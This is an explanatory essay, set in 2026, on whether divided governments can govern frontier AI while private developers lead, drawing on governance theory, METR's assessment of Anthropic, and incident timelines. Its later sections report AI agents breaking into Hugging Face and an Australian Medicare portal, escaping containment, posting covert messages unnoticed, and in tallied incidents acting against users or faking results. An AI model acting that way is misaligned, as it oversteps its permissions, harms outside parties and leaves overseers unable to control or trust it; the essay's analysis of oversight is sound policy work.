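# Can Divided Governments Govern Frontier AI While Private Companies Lead Its Development?

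## The companies, the governments and the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering questions and operating a web browser. A handful of private companies, most of them American, build frontier models and decide what to build next and how quickly. Governments have the legal authority to overrule these companies, but they disagree with one another about whether they should, and some, including the United States, also disagree internally. Whether such divided governments can govern frontier AI became a pressing political question in 2026.

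This year's events explain the timing of the argument. In April Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned that its newest model, Mythos, was too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In July an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, and OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented security incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI posted their support (Mondaq, *AI Regulation Under Pressure*).

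Later that month The New York Times published a survey by Satariano and Kang of how governments were coping with AI. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* draws on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, who described the gap between policy and technology as one of the widest ever. The longer version in The Indian Express describes two-year-old laws with little effect, bills that stall without a vote and international summits that are soon forgotten. Many governments want AI's economic gains but fear its dangers, lack technical staff and worry about falling behind. Many are also waiting for a cue from the United States and China. India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Kenya have chosen a light touch or a wait-and-see approach, while Brazil is debating broader rules. Satariano and Kang conclude that for now governments largely leave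 companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to police themselves.

One episode in the survey shows how AI legislation stalls. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, read Anthropic's April warning and crossed the House floor that day to find Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI. They quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing. Some colleagues wanted to wait until after the midterm elections, others did not want to restrain an industry the President wanted unregulated, and companies lobbied intensely. Five months later the bill had not reached a vote.

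Interviews like these are good evidence of how officials see their position, but weaker evidence of what the rules in force do. Satariano and Kang put the maximum fine under the European Union's AI Act at 7% of annual revenue. That figure is misleading for providers of general-purpose models, whose fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

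### How companies make a frontier model, and where a government could step in

A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or "weights". In the first and usually most expensive stage of training, the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text, code and images, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) traces the data to the web, social media and data brokers, and the computing to cloud infrastructure. The developer then trains the model further, on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program or a person can score, until it follows instructions, declines some requests and can work through long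 jobs.

A government could act before any of this starts by controlling the chips. The US Commerce Department writes the export rules for AI chips. Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to close a loophole in them. Export rules affect foreign developers but do little to direct an American company training a model at home. To do that, a government would have to impose duties on the developer itself, such as requiring a written plan for managing severe risks.

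Testing comes next, although it overlaps with training. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, try to find out whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it stays within its instructions. Agents have made this harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read the agent's steps can miss a huge mistake along the way.

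Governments can run such tests themselves if they have access to the model. In the United States and Britain, that access depends on the company's consent. Anthropic, for example, did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model. The law also covers models least before their release. The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still testing, and the European AI Act generally exempts research and tests that precede a model's release in Europe.

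To release a model, a company usually keeps it on its own or rented computers and sells access to it. People use it through an app, or inside a search engine, browser or voice assistant. A government could require a licence or a passed test before release. No American statute does so, but Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department temporarily held back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under an export law, an improvisation that Representative Ted Lieu called awkward.

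After release, a company that still holds its model can change it, restrict who uses it or switch it off, and a government could order it to do so. A bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. None of this works for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. American officials assessed it but could not recall it.

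Few companies can afford all these stages. A draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained a frontier model and earns at least $500 million a year. That threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Microsoft also has an agreement with the US government for testing its models. The main competitors outside the United States are Chinese, and the best-known European developer is Mistral AI of France.

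### The public bodies

Only a federal statute, passed by Congress, can put lasting duties on developers nationwide. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 2026 eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee and none had come to the floor. The President can move faster because he directs the federal agencies and can issue executive orders to them. He can also bargain with companies. In September 2026 Donald Trump signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with six developers and set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

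The Commerce Department matters because it controls exports and houses the office that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses that longer name, though most documents about the office's work call it CAISI.

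CAISI cannot require developers to hand over a model or block its release. It tests models by agreement with developers, who often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can see what the models can do. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also represents American interests against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the Associated Press found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

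American states can pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides them. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced AI to report catastrophic risks and protects employee whistleblowers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after the President issued an executive order discouraging state regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

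The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. The Chinese government censors chatbot output and has some other rules on AI, while pushing AI development forward. In 2025 it proposed a global body to oversee AI (TRT World, *The limits of global AI control*).

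The United Nations has forums for discussing AI but no regulator. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up an annual dialogue among governments and a scientific panel to assess what researchers know about AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). Neither can compel a company to do anything.

### The argument that companies steer

To steer a technology is to decide in fact where it goes and how fast, with or without a legal right to do so. Many people now say that the companies steer AI. In September 2026 the French President, Emmanuel Macron, warned the General Assembly against depending on "a handful of private actors" to audit AI models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A week later, after the White House signing, Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out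 of control*, wrote that self-regulation had turned from a bet by the companies into state policy. Put in order, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Private companies hold the resources needed to build frontier AI and most of the knowledge of how it behaves.
2. The technology changes faster than governments can make law for it.
3. Divided national politics cannot produce binding rules.
4. No country can govern frontier AI alone, and countries do not coordinate.

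Therefore the companies steer.

There is plenty of evidence that companies have an advantage over governments in AI. Private-sector job advertisements are four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, according to Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap*. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were among the people who briefed the UN Security Council on AI and international security in September 2026. The counterargument is that a regulator does not have to be able to build what it regulates. The US government makes no cars, but it crash-tests them, publishes the results and sets the safety standards. It could use the law to obtain the knowledge of AI that it lacks.

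Supporters of the argument can quote Darren Jones, a British member of Parliament who worked on technology policy in government, on how slowly governments move. He told Satariano and Kang that governments think "in time scales of years, not weeks or months". The European Commission proposed the AI Act about 18 months before ChatGPT was released, and lawmakers had to revise the proposal to cover models of that kind. But a law can impose duties that stay the same as models change, such as reporting serious incidents or submitting to an outside audit, and leave the technical standards to an agency that can update them.

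The argument about divided politics rests mostly on Congress, where there are splits within the parties as well as between them. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes some Democrats seeking compromise with Republicans and others wanting sweeping regulation. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI said it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. But bills being stuck for months is weak evidence that divided governments cannot govern AI, and California and the EU already have binding rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, including more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

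Coordination between countries looks worse. In September 2026 Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly, Xinhua reported. Two days later he and China's President, Xi Jinping, met in Washington without agreeing on safety protocols. That same week 22 leaders endorsed a call for mandatory testing and a possible UN institution. The call was not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not listed among the signatories. But most of the leading developers are American companies, so the US government could set binding rules for most of them without other countries' agreement.

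Even if all four premises hold, they show only that governments do not steer AI development. Perhaps nobody does, and each company may be racing because the others are, at a pace none of them would choose. In his plan for slowing down, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety, which suggests he doubts any one company can slow down alone.

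## What it means to govern a technology

Governing frontier AI means setting rules that change what developers do, being able to check compliance and enforce the rules, and being accountable for them. A company can steer the technology without meeting all these conditions, for example by deciding to make its next model more autonomous.

Influence is weaker than governing because it leaves the decision with someone else. Journalists, investors and customers influence developers, and developers influence governments. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses can influence governments even without lobbying, because officials depend on them for jobs and growth. Coercion takes the decision away by force or threat, but a blackmailer can coerce a company without governing it. Ownership lets a company change its model, sell access to it or delete it, but gives it no rights over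 a competitor's model. A government that nationalised one developer would still need a way to govern the others.

Regulation is a looser idea than governing, which requires some success. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2002) defines regulation as a sustained attempt to change how others behave, according to some defined standard and with a broad outcome in mind. By this definition, a failed attempt is still regulation, though ineffective.

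### Six tests

A body governs frontier AI to the extent that it passes six tests. Several bodies can pass them together, for example, when a parliament makes a rule, an agency enforces it and a court hears appeals.

1. Authority to bind: it can give a developer an order that the developer must obey even if it disagrees. Without this, a rule lasts only as long as the company finds it convenient.
2. Information: it can find out what developers are building and what their models can do. Otherwise it cannot tell when someone breaks a rule, and it may write the wrong rule to begin with.
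3. Timeliness: it can act before the harm it wants to prevent. A ban on releasing a model achieves little once thousands of people have downloaded it.
4. Enforcement: it can stop a forbidden activity, or make disobedience cost more than obedience.
5. Reach: its rules cover every developer whose models matter. If they cover only some, the others can carry on and take customers from those who comply.
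6. Accountability: developers and the public can know the rules in advance, the body gives reasons for its decisions, and someone independent can review them.

The tests of authority, information and enforcement draw on the theory of control systems. Black explains that a system has control only if it can set a standard, gather information and modify behaviour. A thermostat does all three with a target temperature, a sensor and a switch for the boiler. But it would be of little use if it reacted a day late or controlled the heating in only one room of a large house, so timeliness and reach are also tests.

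A thermostat regulates temperature without being accountable to anyone, so the case for accountability has to be made separately. Black warns against assuming that an activity must be accountable just because someone has called it regulation. For frontier AI, the argument is that a body able to halt some of the world's most valuable products could easily use that power to reward friends or punish critics. If it has to give reasons, favours and grudges are harder to hide, and a reviewer can correct honest mistakes. Publishing rules also makes them more effective, because companies need to know the rules to follow them.

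### Commanding and carrying out

Someone can be very powerful and still fail these tests. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann gives the example of the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded on a whim but has trouble reaching subjects who are out of sight.

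Roman and Chinese emperors were in roughly her position. The leaders of a modern democracy, by contrast, cannot kill or expropriate their enemies, but their state can tax wages at source and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day. Mann calls states with a lot of despotic power and little infrastructural power "imperial", and those with the reverse "bureaucratic". Authoritarian states have a lot of both, while feudal states have little of either and so govern mostly through lords, clergy and towns that have their own resources.

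Despotic and infrastructural power are ideal types, and Mann was more tentative about industrial societies than about agrarian ones. Still, they describe two abilities that a government needs for AI. A president who can have a model withdrawn with a phone call has despotic power over its developer. Finding out whether the next model is dangerous takes infrastructural power, in the form of staff who can test it, computers to run it on and a legal right to see the developer's records.

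A state that taxes millions of workers efficiently may have little of this kind of power over a frontier developer. Mann thought that democracies were strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones. But he also found that techniques of power pass back and forth between states and the rest of society. State officials in Mesopotamia developed writing, and traders and village priests later took it up. The Soviet state adopted accounting and surveillance systems like those that capitalist companies had pioneered. A government could acquire frontier developers' methods of testing models in the same way.

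### Power over other people's options

Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, asked who sets the conditions under which everyone else makes decisions. *El poder en la economía mundial* (Strange, 2025), a Spanish translation of a chapter from her 1988 book *States and Markets*, defines relational power as the power of A to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Germany used it in 1940 to send troops through neutral Sweden. Structural power shapes the arrangements within which others have to operate. Strange's short definition, reprinted in Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, is "the power to decide how things shall be done". Lloyd's of London had this power over insurance, because anyone who wanted cover had to accept a system in which small underwriters passed large risks on to bigger firms. Even the Soviet Union accepted the American way of trading grain when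 it needed to buy some.

Strange traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge, and thought that power over knowledge could easily lie partly outside the state. In *Strangely inspired*, Haggart and Germain (2025) divide power over knowledge into control over who may create, share and use it, and the ability to determine whose knowledge counts as expert. They argue that technology companies have gained authority from both, at the expense of public officials and older professions.

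In frontier AI, a company that designs the standard test for a dangerous capability shapes what regulators look for before anyone drafts a rule. The company gives no orders, so someone who looked only for commands would miss its influence. This kind of influence helps explain how companies could steer a technology while obeying every law. It is also harder to challenge, because nobody can appeal to a court against common industry practice.

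Critics complain that Strange never showed clearly how her four sources of power affect one another. Haggart and Germain try to fix this, but their worked example is finance, and they offer it as a roadmap rather than as deep empirical research. The roadmap can help locate the power of AI companies, but it doesn't prove how much they have. Strange argued in 1988 that the US government, together with the corporations that depended on it, still held structural power. She did not think it had passed from governments to companies. Governments also shape other people's options when they decide where companies may sell chips.

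### Four invented cases

Suppose a company finds its new model can break into hospital networks, and delays the release for three months while it adds safeguards. In another country, a minister with broad national security powers orders a company to withdraw a model that went on sale last week. The company complies within hours, and the minister never says what the threat was. Elsewhere, five rivals publicly promise to let outside testers examine every new model for a month before release. They face no penalty for breaking the promise, and a sixth developer does not join. Finally, a parliament bans the release of untested models and sets heavy fines, but gives the agency that enforces the ban only six employees.

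| Test | Company delays its own model | Minister recalls a model | Rivals sign a pledge | Strict law, tiny enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to bind | Over itself only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information | Yes | Unknown | Partly | Very little |
| Timeliness | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Enforcement | Over itself only | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Reach | No | Domestic companies | Signatories | Domestic market, on paper |
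| Accountability | No | No | Partly | Yes |

A company that delays a dangerous model may be acting well, and it probably knows more about the danger than anyone else. But its decision as the owner of one product leaves frontier AI ungoverned, because the company can change its mind next week and a competitor can release an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

The minister comes closer to governing, since she can bind a company against its will and did so quickly, although the model had already been on sale for a week. But she is hard to hold accountable because she gave no reason for her decision. Other developers cannot tell what to avoid, a judge has no reasoning to examine, and the public could not tell if she had acted on a rumour or to favour a competitor. Her power over the company would also not be enough if the model were open-weight.

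The pledge covers more developers than either of these decisions, and the signatories could start keeping it immediately. It might even be regulation in Black's sense, because five companies are trying persistently to change one another's behaviour. They will keep the pledge while testing costs little or while breaking it would embarrass them. But it does not amount to governing, because nobody can make a signatory with a finished model wait when it hears that the sixth developer is about to release one.

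The law fails because six people cannot examine the models of a dozen developers. They will end up reading the developers' own test reports instead. Some companies will obey anyway, on their lawyers' advice or for fear that the agency will single them out, so the parliament does govern a little. Its problem is also the easiest of the four to fix, because money can buy staff and computers but cannot give the five rivals authority over the sixth.

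### Governing without a government

Some scholars would give the pledge more credit. They call regulation "decentred" when it comes from many parts of society, such as professions, technical committees and large companies, and does not depend on the state. *Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001) sets out the view that governments neither have nor should have a monopoly on regulation. Much of the case for this view is that no single actor, in industry or government, knows enough to solve a complex problem. A developer knows how it trained a model, a bank's security staff know how attackers are using it, and a hospital finds out what happens when tired doctors rely on it.

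Power is also scattered. Credit-rating agencies constrain governments by grading their bonds, although they have no legal authority over them. In AI, an insurer could refuse to cover businesses that use untested models, and a cloud company could refuse to host those models. People who take this view therefore favour mixed arrangements of public and private bodies, in which the state may participate fully or be only what Black calls a "threatening shadow" in the background.

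The political economist Elinor Ostrom worked on a related idea, polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision-making are formally independent of one another. Evidence from the field and the laboratory gives it some support. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers produced more rice and had channels in better repair than those run by the government. In laboratory games, groups of eight players shared a resource that they could easily ruin by taking too much. Groups that could not talk overused it badly. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return after paying the fines.

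The objection is that such arrangements may have no body able to prohibit anything. According to Mann, no complex society has lasted without some central authority that makes binding rules. He argues that custom fails when something new appears, bargaining over everything is too inefficient, and force alone soon loses its effect. He accepts that one state need not make all the rules, but notes that most societies have wanted a monopoly over those that protect life and property. His argument is about whole societies, and a society with a strong state can still leave many technologies to their makers and users. It applies to frontier AI only if the models can endanger life or property on a large scale. Anthropic's April warning about Mythos is some reason to think they can.

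The irrigation systems also differ from the AI industry in who gets hurt. A farmer who takes too much water harms neighbours he has to face at the next meeting, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack on a hospital have no say in how developers govern themselves. Polycentric groups also sometimes relied on the state. Californian water producers whose pumping was drawing seawater into their wells met in a private association, but they also fought one another in court and asked the legislature for a new public district. Some of the best evidence for polycentric governance therefore comes from places where a court could make a final ruling.

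Accountability is the other weak point of decentred regulation. Black herself describes the question of which values should apply to it, and how to secure them, as among "the least worked through". A citizen can vote against a minister or ask a court to review her decision, but has no similar way to challenge an insurer's list of approved models. Black's later *Constitutionalising Regulatory Governance Systems* takes up the wider problem of keeping those with delegated power within constitutional norms.

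### When divided power helps

If governing needs a body that can say no, that body still need not hold all the power, and the minister's case suggests that it should not. A court that could overturn her order, or a parliament that could make her explain it, would divide power and make her decision more trustworthy. Such limits need not weaken the state. Mann points out that Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union did, although its government had far less despotic power.

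Division also lets governments learn. Nobody yet knows whether licensing, outside audits or liability for damage would work best for frontier models. If three jurisdictions each try one, governments can compare the results, while a single world regulator that chose badly might take years to find out. A second regulator can also catch a danger that the first has missed or been persuaded by a company to ignore. Nor would a single authority necessarily be more efficient. Studies of policing in American cities in the 1970s found no large centralised department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across a range of measures.

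Policing is a more forgiving case than frontier AI, however, because a town with a poor police force mostly harms its own residents and can copy its neighbour the next year. If one country's lax rules allow the release of an open-weight model that helps people to make weapons, every other country faces the danger too. Policy experiments are valuable when mistakes stay local and governments can reverse them, but the most serious harms from frontier AI may be neither local nor reversible.

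Much therefore depends on how a government divides its power. Giving the writing, enforcement and review of rules to separate bodies mainly improves accountability. Giving several bodies a veto over any new rule mainly slows rule-making. When agencies issue contradictory orders, a company can choose which to obey. Mann observes that quick responses require concentrated decision-making. This is a real drawback of dividing power when models change within months. A government could reduce it by dividing the decision over time. For example, a law could let a minister suspend a model immediately for 30 days, but require her to publish her reasons and persuade a court before extending the order.

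## What the companies' lead consists of

Frontier developers have more money, computing power and specialist staff than governments. They also work with unreleased models, and they usually know that a model exists and how it behaves long before any government does. A government could reduce some of these disadvantages by spending more, but learning how the newest models behave is harder. That knowledge matters most for governing, because a minister can suspend a dangerous model only if she knows that it exists and what it can do.

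### Money, computers and staff

The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research and development outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the years differ, the public figure leaves out military research, and the private one covers AI businesses of every kind. But the gap is so wide that in February 2026 OpenAI researchers found it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

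Much of this money goes on computing power, which developers need to run their models as well as to train them. A company can set many copies of its best model to work on its own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. The number is offhand, but a government with access to the same model would still get much less out of it.

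Examining a model costs far less than building one, so regulators do not need to match the companies' spending. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has tested models from the leading developers for years. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times what CAISI, the federal testing office, gets in a year. The federal government spends $3.3 billion on AI research, 330 times CAISI's annual budget, so if it cannot afford to test frontier models properly, that is because it has chosen to spend the money on other things.

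Staff are harder for governments to find. According to Business Standard, a 2026 UN report found that many governments, including some in advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to keep pace with AI. The European Commission's small AI safety unit has to cover every major developer.

The developers' employees may also be getting more done. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls at Anthropic, employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as each of its workers. Even a much smaller gain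 would make headcounts a poor guide to the gap between companies and governments, since governments do not have these models.

### Models that only their developers have

Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. METR, which saw data about them, calls them Models 2, 3 and 4.

Estimates of how fast AI is progressing depend on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic estimated in its Haiku 5.5 documentation that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR put the figure at 1.9 because it included the newer internal models. The difference is well within the margin of error, but thezvi argues that the internal models also make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, which the public models alone could not rule out.

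Unreleased models can also do damage before anyone outside the company knows about them. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards usual in public models got into an Australian government website. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach in July involved GPT-5.6 Sol and what Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* calls an advanced internal prototype. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before their public release.

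### What METR found inside Anthropic

A government could in principle order a company to hand over an unreleased model, but it would have to know which model to ask for and what to look for in it. At present, developers largely design the safety tests themselves, and the UN report concluded that governments depend on what the companies choose to disclose. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they regulate, but the models have changed by the time they have enough.

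The evidence is especially thin on how far AI is speeding up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of it consists of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Rising scores may not show how much work models do in a real laboratory, or whether they help safety research as much as research to make models more powerful. A regulator would want to know both, because a developer whose safety work is falling behind needs more supervision.

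METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best view outsiders have had of this. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithms, internal surveys, and documents on research its models had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 staff, though some sensitive topics were off limits and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

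Anthropic compiles an index from its models' benchmark scores, and METR compared how quickly it rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two, which does not mean that its models became twice as capable. After considering other evidence, METR also estimated that the pace of improvement had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

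METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that using AI in the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain. People were still in charge and AI mostly assisted them, but METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. It found no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

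The estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and much valuable research is hard to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR studied only Anthropic, so OpenAI or Google could be accelerating more or less.

Readers cannot resolve these doubts themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and their agreement allowed Anthropic to cut any non-public information. METR could only describe its level of access, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

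Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give rivals "a roadmap" to "go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

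This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a government, since governments routinely keep commercial and military secrets. Congress could obtain the evidence with a subpoena, as thezvi recommends. Until it does, METR, a charity that Anthropic invited in, knows more about the company's pace of research than Congress, which could regulate the company. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on developers for access to their models, and any of them could stop granting it.

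METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, along with a private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An official who relied on the company's own account would therefore have overestimated how much time there was. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion and did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research.

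Experts without inside access did not do much better. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, who adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. Thezvi was not surprised, and thinks the companies' public statements had already suggested as much. But a government can hardly base a rule on developers' statements about their own progress if it cannot tell realistic estimates from marketing.

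### How late governments find out

Companies do not always know what their models are doing either. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and that the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

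| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery of it | 18 June to 11 August | 54 |
| From the discovery to OpenAI's email to the government | 11 August to 10 September | 30 |
| From the email to the agency's confirmation of a vulnerability | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From the confirmation to the Prime Minister's announcement | 15 to 24 September | 9 |

These dates come mainly from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for public reports of security problems. The responsible agency, Services Australia, checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

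The Australian government was slow too, and its own systems had failed to detect the breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). But it received no warning for the first 84 of the 98 days. A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them would have saved about 27 of those days, but it would not have shortened the first 54, when OpenAI did not know about the breach either. The company found it only by going back over what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To shorten that stage, a government would have to make developers monitor their agents more closely while the agents are working.

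OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's procedures had not been good enough. On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that do not seem to include the Medicare breach. Under the framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Waiting to publish can be sensible, since an announcement could alert attackers to a weakness before it is repaired, but that does not explain waiting a month to tell the government that owned the website.

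The public heard about the July breach of Hugging Face much sooner. The press had reported OpenAI's disclosure by the 21st. Three days later Reuters, citing its sources, reported that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's activity for a week. (Public Citizen, a consumer group, cited both reports in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) of 29 July.) By 22 July, Representative Greg Casar was calling for mandatory safety tests and disclosure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). Within days, House members proposed a bill on security audits, and the Senate Commerce Committee discussed the breach at a hearing the following week.

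More than two months after the breach, senators were still asking OpenAI for basic facts about what had happened. In a letter on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and to explain how it had failed to notice them posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. Answers were due by 24 September. Senator Josh Hawley sent another 16 questions, with answers due on 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

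Two experts, in an argument reported by Common Dreams, pointed out that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. METR's president was among those who gave testimony about it to the Senate on 30 September.

Two cases are too few to calculate a typical delay, especially since only incidents that became known can be studied. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed agents getting into outside systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Blumenthal's letter repeats an OpenAI employee's remark, first published in *Time*, that related incidents had been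 "happening for a while" inside the company.

### Choosing who may use Mythos

Knowing about a dangerous model first also lets a company decide who gets it. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April 2026, it chose who could use the preview version, and so in effect decided whose systems would be safest. A model that finds weaknesses in software is valuable to both attackers and defenders. An organisation with early access can find and repair its own weaknesses before anyone exploits them, while one without access has to hope that nobody else builds a similar model first.

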